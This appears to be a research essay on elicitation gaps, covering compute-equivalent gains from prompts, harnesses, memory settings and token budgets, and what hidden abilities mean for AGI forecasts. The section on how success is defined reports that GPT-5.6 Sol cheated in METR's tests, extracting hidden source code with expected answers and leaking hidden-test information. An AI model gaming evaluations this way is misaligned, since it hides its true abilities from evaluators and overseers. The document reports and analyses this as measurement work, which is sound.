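*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) measures each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how much additional training compute would raise performance by the same amount. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. The paper applies this measure to prompts, tools, light further training, methods of choosing among several answers, and harnesses. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that manages a model's prompts, memory, tools and repeated attempts.

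The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with one unit of compute solves 40% of a set of problems with a plain prompt and 55% with a better one. With the plain prompt, the developer's larger models solve 45% after two units of training compute, 50% after four and 55% after eight. The better prompt therefore improves the score as much as an eightfold increase in training compute.

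A larger model rarely matches p* exactly. If the developer's largest model had used four units and solved 50%, we would know only that the gain exceeds 4. Most of Davidson and colleagues' figures are lower bounds like this. For example, worked examples with written reasoning raised the GSM8K score of PaLM's 62-billion-weight version by more than moving to the 540-billion-weight version did. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times the compute, and the gain is at least about 9.

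### The 2023 estimates and their costs

Davidson and colleagues estimated each method's gain and cost from other research, usually one paper per method, rather than running their own experiments. The table gives a selection of their estimates. Costs per answer are multiples of the model's usual cost.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
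|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks; about 2 on two other benchmarks | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 times |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions; no significant gain on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
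| Agent harness (LATS) | Over 10 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| Trained checker that picks one of 100 answers | Over 26 on school arithmetic | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Instruction training (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods studied had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically used less than 1% of the original compute. Many organisations can therefore afford these improvements, though few can afford to train a leading model from scratch.

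The cost per answer is less favourable. LATS searches through many partial solutions, which Davidson and colleagues estimate takes 80 model calls instead of one. With LATS, GPT-3.5 did better on HumanEval than GPT-4 did with ordinary few-shot prompting, and outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 took about ten times the compute to train. But a model trained with ten times the compute usually costs at most about ten times as much to run, so the larger model would probably be cheaper for someone who needs millions of answers. LATS is more useful for showing that an ability is within reach, or for a few difficult problems that justify the expense.

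### Why the estimates are rough

Davidson and colleagues stress that a gain of 9 on one benchmark doesn't make a model as useful as one trained with nine times the compute. More pretraining tends to improve performance on almost everything, while access to a calculator improves only arithmetic. They also warn that researchers may report the benchmarks on which their method looks best.

Their summary figure for chain of thought, over 9 on "many benchmarks", also overstates the detailed results. The gain was about 9 on GSM8K, another set of arithmetic problems and a set of sports questions. It was over 67 on one letter puzzle and less than 9 on most of the other benchmarks. These figures are probably too high, because Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size. A properly trained version would have scored higher without any enhancement, so the gain would have been smaller.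 When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with data on more recent models, they got much lower figures.

The few-shot estimate also has a weak baseline. It comes from OpenAI's original GPT-3 results, where Reynolds and McDonell found that a trivial change of format improved one model's zero-shot translation score by almost 15 points. If the plain SuperGLUE prompts were similarly poor, much of the 26-point gain reflects bad wording rather than the value of examples.

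The gain also depends on model size, as shown by the PaLM scores that Kojima and colleagues reported for "Let's think step by step" on GSM8K. If plain-prompt scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights, the phrase gives almost no gain (about 1.1) for the 8-billion-weight model, a gain of about 4 for the 62-billion-weight model, and a gain of over 100,000 for the largest. The last figure is not credible, and it is so high because the plain score was hardly rising with size, so no realistic amount of extra training would have matched the phrase. Davidson and colleagues met the same problem when they estimated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of methods on competition mathematics, and they described some of their results as implausibly high.

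Nobody knows how the gains combine. Multiplying the table's figures for few-shot prompting, chain of thought and LATS would give over 2,300, but the methods overlap because LATS already has the model reason in steps. Davidson and colleagues suspect returns diminish as methods accumulate, but they found too few studies to check. The nine-step example, which multiplies the effects of weak testing choices, is uncertain for the same reason. By that method, nine losses of 10% each would leave 39% of a model's performance. This assumes the losses are independent, but Gringras and Salahshoor, who made the example, acknowledge that a good choice on one setting can make up for a poor one on another.

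### Elicitation effort compared with a new model generation

METR (2024), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, measured the gap on 195 tasks it assembled, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple online game and answering hard science questions with web access. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

The pretrained GPT-4 had a success rate of 5% in a simple harness that let it run commands on a computer. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, reached 30% in the same harness. Working with the same model, METR's staff then rewrote the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

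OpenAI's further training was light but improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness, or about one model generation. By the same measure, METR's own work added perhaps a third of a generation and possibly nothing. Users already had the larger gain because OpenAI had built it into the product.

METR gives reasons why both numbers may be inaccurate. Its staff spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so the 5% is probably too low. They included some groups of tasks only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at one of them, which may exaggerate differences between agents of about that ability. On the other hand, the best performance may be higher than measured, because METR had no direct access to GPT-4's weights and left out obvious methods, such as training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. METR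 expected substantial room for improvement to remain. The reasoning models that OpenAI released from September 2024 suggest that it was right, although researchers still disagree about whether training these models revealed ability or added it.

The experiment also shows how arbitrary a "default" can be. With the same model, two open-source harnesses popular at the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one. A tester who had started from either would have reported a larger gain from METR's improvements.

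### What prompts alone contribute today

The best recent evidence on elaborate prompting comes from agents that write software. METR usually tests them with two general harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has the model propose several actions and rate them before taking one. Critics suspected that tests with these harnesses understated what models could do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their own products, Claude Code and Codex. Both products use much longer and more detailed prompts, including instructions to keep a to-do list.

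In February, METR (2026) used time horizons to compare Claude Code with ReAct and Codex with Triframe. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. To judge whether a difference was due to chance, METR recalculated the result many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither had a clear advantage. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%.

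The detailed instructions sometimes seemed to hurt performance. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR's tester thought this might reflect a strong tendency to tick off items on a list.

METR's tests of Claude Code and Codex are evidence that careful professional prompting now adds little on long software tasks, at least compared with a competent simple harness. The tests don't isolate the effect of the prompts, because the harnesses also differ in their tools and structure, and a better prompt could have made up for a worse tool. Claude Code and Codex are also designed to work with a person who answers questions, but METR's tests had no user, and GPT-5 with Codex ended many runs by offering further help.

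Wording could still have larger effects on other kinds of task, but the result fits the pattern that a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" adds little once developers have trained models to reason without it.

### Tools and the structure of the harness

Harnesses can make more difference when they change which tools a model has or how it divides up the work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the best outside harnesses with a minimal one on SWE-bench software repairs. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better harnesses raised the average success rate by "almost 40%". AISI doesn't specify whether that means percentage points or a relative increase. More recent tests show signs that the gap is narrowing. Harnesses may matter less for newer models, but AISI notes that the benchmark may also be close to its ceiling, or that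 builders may need time to adapt their harnesses to each new model.

Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a gap of similar size from Pimpale and colleagues, who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. Starace, an independent researcher, tested five newer models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran the models in three harnesses: a ReAct loop, one that had the model write a plan and carry it out, and one that split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

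On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points but GPT-5.5's by only 6. The results didn't support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, gained the most from the structured harnesses on these questions.

The 28-point gap is hard to interpret for three reasons. First, a software fault interrupted many of Opus's runs in the two structured harnesses. The gap is 28 points if we exclude those runs and 14 if we count them as failures. Second, the ReAct loop had a web browser instead of the search tool and text editor that the other two harnesses shared. Third, Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to limit costs. Making the model write a plan may have partly restored that reasoning, so the gap could be smaller with reasoning on.

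*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study of coding harnesses, found a smaller effect on success. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and all but the largest difference could have been due to chance. The harness had a much larger effect on the number of tokens used per solved task, which differed by up to 40 times.

### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

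The largest recent gap from a change of harness comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Humans can solve all of the games, and an agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with them.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The model used different amounts of reasoning for those two scores, so the fair comparison is between scores in the same row of this table.

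| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

ARC Prize says the two harnesses serve different purposes. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions. It supplies all the information a game requires, but the model must decide what to put in the notes it carries forward. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. It preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses a long history instead of losing it.

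OpenAI had already tested how much these features matter, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public version of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. Neither change gave the model any information about the games, so this is good evidence that poor memory had hidden some of its ability. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found an even larger effect.

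The table also shows how misleading it can be to compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% reflects the change of model, and the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% reflects the change of harness.

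The gap for Astra is clearly an elicitation gap, since the weights were the same in both tests. But OpenAI knew about it and uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so the better set-up was already normal for many users, unlike the one behind the Standard score. Anyone who had based a forecast on that score would have underestimated Astra at these games, but the ability they missed was already in use.

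Tools may close the gap for other models too. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness, against an official score of 30.16%. This is a company's claim about its own product, and the two figures are comparable only if they come from the same games. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and programs to track the state of each game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

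### Longer runs and repeated attempts

An agent can also fail because it runs out of tokens. AISI notes that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for one of its simulated cyberattacks, "The Last Ones". No model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

The Decoder, a news site, reported that about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks could be solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. It also reported that in AISI's work on software engineering benchmarks, success rates rose by about 25% when the budget increased from one million to ten million tokens. In tests of hacking ability that AISI caps at 2.5 million tokens, the newest models already succeed almost every time on the longest tasks. Without the cap, according to AISI, success rates are so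 high that it can't calculate a time horizon.

A larger token budget doesn't always improve performance. When METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed. Extra tokens help when the agent is still making progress as it reaches its limit, which depends on both the model and the task.

Tokens can also be used to make many separate attempts at a problem. Davidson and colleagues estimated the value of doing this from AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. A version with 300 million weights that generated a million solutions to each problem did better than one with 9 billion weights that generated a thousand. They put the gain from generating a thousand times as many solutions at over 100. The method worked because the contest problems came with sample tests, which software could use to discard most of the wrong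 programs before submitting ten.

### How the definition of success changes the result

Testers also have to decide which outcomes count as successes, and that decision can matter more than the harness. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with ReAct. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

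The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest for the same model and the same runs. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. That fits the lowest estimate best, since 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude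 Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out.

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. If cheating counts as success instead, the model gets credit for software engineering when it has shown skill at finding flaws in a test. That skill matters for security, but the time horizon isn't supposed to measure it.

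METR believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. A tester who tries many set-ups and keeps the one with the highest score could therefore choose the one that encourages the most cheating. To find out how much of the gain is genuine, the tester would have to close the loopholes and rerun the same set-ups.

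## What a hidden gap implies for AGI timelines

Step 5 of the argument is that hidden abilities imply an earlier date for AGI. How much earlier depends on the size of the hidden gain, how fast AI is improving anyway, and whether the forecast already includes the gain. The calculations below use round numbers to illustrate how these factors combine, not to estimate when AGI will arrive.

### Converting a gain into years

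Many forecasts follow effective training compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Suppose that it grows g-fold a year, that it stands at C today, and that AGI arrives when it reaches some higher level C*. The wait in years is then

ln(C*/C) / ln g.

Now suppose that a better prompt or harness has a compute-equivalent gain of m. Today's models then perform as if developers had trained them with m × C, and the wait falls to ln(C*/(m × C)) / ln g. Subtracting one from the other gives the time saved:

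ln m / ln g years.

C* cancels out, so two forecasters who agree on m and g should shorten their forecasts by the same number of years, even if one expects AGI in five years and the other in fifty. The table shows this reduction.

| Hidden gain (m) | g = 3 | g = 5 | g = 10 | g = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

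The gain of 9 is Davidson and colleagues' figure for chain of thought on several benchmarks, and it is probably too high for most tasks. In his June 2024 essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of the series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that computing power was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold, and efficiency by about the same. Together these rates make g about 10, so a ninefold gain would save about a year.

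The time saved grows only with the logarithm of m, so a hidden gain must be very large to move a forecast far. At g = 10, bringing AGI forward by a decade would take a ten-billion-fold gain. The same gain saves more time when ordinary progress is slower. If developers ran short of chips, money or training text and g fell to 3, a ninefold gain would save two years instead of about one.

The formula also treats m as one number, but a method that gives a gain of a factor of 9 on arithmetic may give none on other work. AGI has to do nearly all kinds of work, so its arrival date depends on m for the tasks that improve last.

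### Gaps that widen or close

A gap that grows every year speeds up progress under the best set-up. If effective compute grows g-fold a year under the default set-up and the gap grows h-fold a year, effective compute under the best set-up grows g × h-fold a year. Suppose AGI needs 100,000 times today's effective compute, about the increase Aschenbrenner expected in the four years after GPT-4. At g = 10, that would take five years if the gap stayed constant.

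| Hidden gain | Wait (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| Ninefold, fixed | 4.0 |
| None today, doubling every year | 3.8 |
| Ninefold today, doubling every year | 3.1 |

A fixed gain shortens the wait for AGI by one year, however long the wait is. The doubling gap shortens it by 23%, which would be 2.3 years on a ten-year wait. People who expect hidden abilities to matter a lot over long periods therefore need evidence that the gap is widening, which the size of today's gap doesn't provide.

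Some of the evidence points to a widening gap. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did not help the smallest PaLM model with school arithmetic, but it helped the largest a great deal. More recently, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compared models' time horizons with and without written reasoning. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, because most of the improvement since then has come from reasoning that models write out. But the models' default set-up now includes written reasoning, so only a forecaster who tested them without it would be misled. Redwood Research also notes that its figures for unwritten reasoning are a lower bound, since models may respond poorly to requests for very short answers.

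Other evidence suggests that the gap is narrowing. METR found that elaborate professional harnesses gave no clear advantage over simple ones on long software tasks, and AISI saw signs that the benefit of outside harnesses was shrinking.

A closing gap can have the opposite effect and make forecasts too early. Suppose default scores have been rising as if compute grew 15-fold a year, with a tenfold rise coming from training and the other 1.5-fold from developers building known tricks into their products. Once developers have built in all the known tricks, growth falls back to tenfold. A forecaster who extrapolated the default scores would expect to cover the 100,000-fold distance in 4.3 years, when it would take five.

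### Counting the same gain twice

The formula applies only if the forecaster left out the gain from better prompting. Someone who measured today's models with a poor prompt but expects AGI to use a good one should subtract ln m / ln g years. If the forecaster fitted the trend to scores from the best known set-ups, the trend already includes the gain, and subtracting any time for it would count it twice.

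Double counting is easy to miss because the trend already includes gains from new elicitation methods. Record scores since 2022 have come from systems that used written reasoning, voting among several answers, tools and reinforcement learning as each became available. If a new method worth a factor of 9 arrived every two years, it would multiply annual growth by about 3, and a trend with an underlying g of 10 would appear to have a g of 30. Anyone who extends that trend assumes that new methods will keep arriving at the same pace.

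The trend already reflects the gaps that opened in the past. The standard reply to people who call elicitation gains one-off is that each new model opens a new gap. That may well be true, but it would justify an earlier date than the trend gives only if new gaps opened faster than before or were larger. If they stopped opening, the forecast would be too early. The 100,000-fold distance takes 3.4 years at 30-fold growth a year and five years at tenfold growth.

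### The MATH forecasts of 2021

The best-documented case of forecasters underestimating AI in this way involves MATH, a benchmark of 12,000 competition problems for school students. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group, which had released MATH, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted what the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks would be on 30 June of each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

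When the best score on MATH was 6.9%, the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for June 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Google announced a score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, three years earlier than the forecasters expected.

The result, 50.3%, lay far out in the tail of the forecasters' probability distribution. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which might have made them look more confident than they were. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions, said he was 90% sure that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a forecast without the limit. The group put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile for 2026, so it saw roughly a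 one in four chance of a higher score even four years later.

Progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was also much faster than the forecasters had predicted, with a score of about 68% against a forecast of 57.1%. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than predicted, but progress was slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether image classifiers can handle deliberately altered images.

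A reader commenting on the review offered a plausible reason for the error on MATH. As the reader remembered it, the only results available in 2021 were for GPT-2 with extra training and GPT-3 with a few solved examples, and neither used chain of thought or voting. The scores were therefore a poor guide to what a better set-up could achieve. The reader argued that forecasters should spread their probabilities more widely when few models and set-ups have been tried on a benchmark. Scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

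### What produced the 50.3%

The record was set by Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They trained PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics, then applied self-consistency, which means voting among many answers. The table shows these steps separately for the 540-billion-weight model.

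| System | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8.8 | 56.5 |
| After mathematical training (Minerva) | 33.6 | 58.8 |
| Minerva with voting | 50.3 | 78.5 |

The MATH score rose 43.4 points from 6.9% in 2021. Moving to PaLM accounts for 1.9 points, mathematical training for 24.8, and voting among 64 answers for 16.7. Only voting left the model's weights unchanged, so about two-fifths of the surprising rise was an elicitation gain in the strict sense. The largest model processed 26 billion tokens in its mathematical training, which is far too much to count as light training that only brings out an existing ability.

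The effect of step-by-step reasoning is harder to isolate because the MATH prompt contained four worked problems and the main results include no MATH score for a model that answered immediately. PaLM's 8.8% suggests that written steps alone were not enough for competition mathematics, since GPT-2, a much smaller model, had scored 6.9% a year earlier. OpenAI's davinci-002 scored 19.1% when it wrote one solution per question, already enough to beat the forecast of 12.7%. The later gains probably also depended on written steps, since the new training text was largely written mathematics, and voting relies on a model reaching the same answer by several routes.

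The split was different on GSM8K, where mathematical training added 2.3 points and voting added 19.7. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) attributes Minerva's gains largely to chain of thought and to choosing among sampled answers. That fairly describes the GSM8K result, but it leaves out mathematical training, which was the largest cause of the gain on MATH, the result that shocked forecasters.

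Minerva had more hidden ability than voting brought out. When the 62-billion-weight version made 256 attempts at each MATH problem, at least one final answer was right for 84.5% of the problems, while voting scored 43.4%. Lewkowycz and colleagues read some of the solutions and found that some right answers came from faulty reasoning. They estimated the true figure at more than 68%. A forecaster who had seen this in 2022 would have had reason to expect further rapid gains. By mid-2024, according to Aschenbrenner, the best scores exceeded 90%, though those models had different weights and much more training.

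The compute formula gives roughly the right answer here. Davidson and colleagues estimated that Minerva's training and voting together were worth over 2,000 times the training compute on two mathematics benchmarks. At g = 10 that is 3.3 years, and the forecasters were off by three years. The close match is partly luck, since the estimate is a rough lower bound and the forecasters weren't extrapolating compute. The comparison with two broader science benchmarks is more useful. On those, the same methods were worth a factor of just over 6, or 0.8 years, about a quarter as many years as in mathematics.

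In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following June. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, so he had slightly overestimated progress, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th. One person's forecasts for one year are weak evidence, but they fit the view that the gain was one-off. By then the published score included written reasoning and voting, so extrapolating from it no longer left them out.

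### "Unhobbling" as a separate driver

Aschenbrenner gives hidden abilities a larger place in his forecast than most writers do. He describes three drivers of progress: computing power, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. His main example is chain of thought. Before it, he writes, using a language model was like making a person answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that came to mind. He estimates that chain of thought helps on mathematics and reasoning problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in compute. His other examples include instruction training, tools, longer inputs and harnesses.

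He concluded that AGI, meaning a system that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Most of that forecast comes from the compute and efficiency trends, and his main graph leaves out unhobbling. He says unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale as those trends, but thinks its gains are roughly as large. In his account, unhobbling mainly changes the kind of system people get, from a chatbot to an agent that works alone for weeks.

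This arrangement avoids the simplest form of double counting, since Aschenbrenner doesn't multiply the growth rate by the value of each trick. But he measures past progress by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and GPT-4's performance already included instruction training and written reasoning. Repeating that jump would therefore take a similar amount of new unhobbling as well as more compute. He expects both, but allows that unhobbling might not go far enough, leaving people with "merely expert chatbots".

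His most specific claim concerned what he called a "test-time compute overhang". He estimated that in mid-2024 a model could reason coherently for only hundreds of tokens. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, that equals a few minutes' work, while millions of tokens would equal months. He cited a 2021 study by Jones of the board game Hex, in which about 16 times more computation during play made up for ten times less training. If language models behaved the same way, using 10,000 times more tokens well might be worth about 1,000 times the training compute, or three years of progress at g = 10.

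He guessed that a modest amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to check their work and make plans. He identified the next large gain correctly, since three months later OpenAI released its preview of o1, which was trained in roughly this way. Whether o1 confirms his account of where the gain came from depends on whether reinforcement learning reveals hidden abilities or builds new ones, which is still disputed. Forecasters should count any newly built ability in g. The Hex comparison is a weak basis for a numerical estimate, since Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner.

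Other people who revised their expectations in 2022 cited results that depended on written reasoning, not the technique alone. *What if we don't need a hard left turn to reach AGI* (2022) reported that progress in language models had led many people to update their AGI timelines. It predicted that people would come to see Minerva, which it described as generating step-by-step solutions, as the year's most important advance. Lifland, commenting on Steinhardt's review, called the progress "very surprising" and said he would think about what it meant for his timelines.

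### Running out of tricks, and paying for them

Critics object that elicitation gains run out. For example, Lewkowycz and colleagues found that voting over 64 answers per question gave 97% of the accuracy on MATH that voting over very large numbers of answers gave. Once testers have that gain, they need a new idea to get another. Developers also train successful methods into their next models, as they did with written reasoning.

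Defenders of the claim that new gaps will keep appearing can point to Aschenbrenner's list of the handicaps that models still had in 2024. Models had no long-term memory, could hardly use a computer, mostly didn't think before answering and could manage only short exchanges. Developers have since made large improvements on several of these, and new gaps have appeared elsewhere. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 changed with its memory settings. Davidson and colleagues also expected further gains, partly because many methods work only once a model is large enough, but said nobody knew how the gains grow with training compute. The past evidence for the claim is decent, but it doesn't show whether gaps are appearing faster.

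Some gains are also less useful than the formula implies because they require extra computation for each answer. Suppose that chain of thought is worth a ninefold increase in training compute but makes each answer cost ten times as much, and that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold a year. At g = 10, the ability appears 0.95 years early, but its price takes a year to fall back to the original level, so a buyer who can't pay more than that gains nothing. This example overstates the problem because larger models also cost more to run, but it shows that a hidden gain can bring forward the first demonstration of an ability by much more than its everyday use.

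Prices can fall faster than that. Aschenbrenner estimated that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH fell nearly 1,000-fold in less than two years. At that rate, after about 14 months, the 64 answers per question that Minerva needed would cost what one answer cost at the start.

### What recent forecasts assume

Recent forecasts often use time horizons instead of training compute, which makes the same correction simple. If a better set-up multiplies a model's time horizon by k, the predicted date moves earlier by log₂ k doubling times. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated from a doubling time of 170 days and estimated that models would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. A set-up that doubled the horizon would bring that date forward by 170 days, unless the measured horizons already included the gain.

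The same post treats GPT-5 as a sign that reinforcement learning was working better for OpenAI than more pretraining. Extending the trend for four years assumes that these gains continue, whatever their source, though the post does not say that its forecast depends on this. If reinforcement learning mainly exposes abilities that a model already gained in pretraining, the trend should slow as fewer hidden abilities remain.

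The choice of tasks can shift a forecast as much as the choice of set-up. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a later Redwood post about software engineering (SWE), reports that time horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked tasks than on METR's tasks, and that a factor well above 100 is plausible. Its author had expected a factor of about four. The unexpected factor of 5 equals 2.3 doublings, or about 13 months at 170 days per doubling, and less time if doublings are faster.

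This isn't an elicitation gap, because METR's tasks may be harder for models in ways that matter for real work. According to Redwood Research, time horizons are shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. A forecaster who corrected only for the easily checked tasks would make the same mistake as a tester who reports only the prompts that worked.

The author did expect faster progress as a result, but for a different reason. Models that are more useful than expected can speed up AI research, which raises the growth rate g as soon as researchers start using the hidden ability. Even a one-off discovery could therefore have a lasting effect. The size of that effect depends on how much of AI research is easily checked work, and on whether researchers are short of labour or of computing power for experiments.

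When a forecast is wrong, the reason can also be unclear. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) says its author's mid-January prediction of software time horizons for the year looked "clearly too conservative" by early March. A measured horizon rises when a model improves and also when someone tests it in a better harness, so the miss doesn't show which of the two the forecaster underestimated. To separate them, testers would have to run old models in new set-ups.

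### Abilities that nobody is using

The deployment gap is a separate issue, and in January OpenAI tried to measure it by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the typical user, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Among people who used the business version every month, 19% had never tried its data analysis, 14% its reasoning and 12% its search.

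OpenAI set these figures beside its results on GDPval, a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, on which GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on about 70% of tasks. The figures show that use is uneven, but they are weaker evidence of how much value people are missing. Someone with easy questions needs few reasoning tokens, and a heavy user may have harder work. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticized OpenAI for equating heavier use of reasoning with higher productivity, and pointed out that OpenAI would be the main beneficiary of increased use. Three days before the report appeared, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) had defined the overhang by the value that people capture from AI, which token counts can't measure.

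Mollick makes the strongest case that existing models are capable enough to have large effects. In September he wrote in One Useful Thing that the best models can reliably do "weeks worth of human work when properly guided and harnessed", and that this ability is barely used. GPT-6 Astra turned Zork, a text adventure from 1977, into a 3D action game for him. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reconstructed Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogues, identifying about 5,000 books and placing them among 27,000 shelf slots. Mollick says he chose the projects and knew the subjects well enough to notice mistakes, so his examples show what a model can do when guided by a knowledgeable person, which is less than AGI would need to do.

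In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that the gap exists because models improve faster than people can adapt. He was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development. Thompson thinks Amodei's safety concern is sincere, but adds that a slowdown would suit the AI companies because it would give everyone time to use what already exists. If Thompson is right, AI's economic effects would continue during a pause in training as users caught up.

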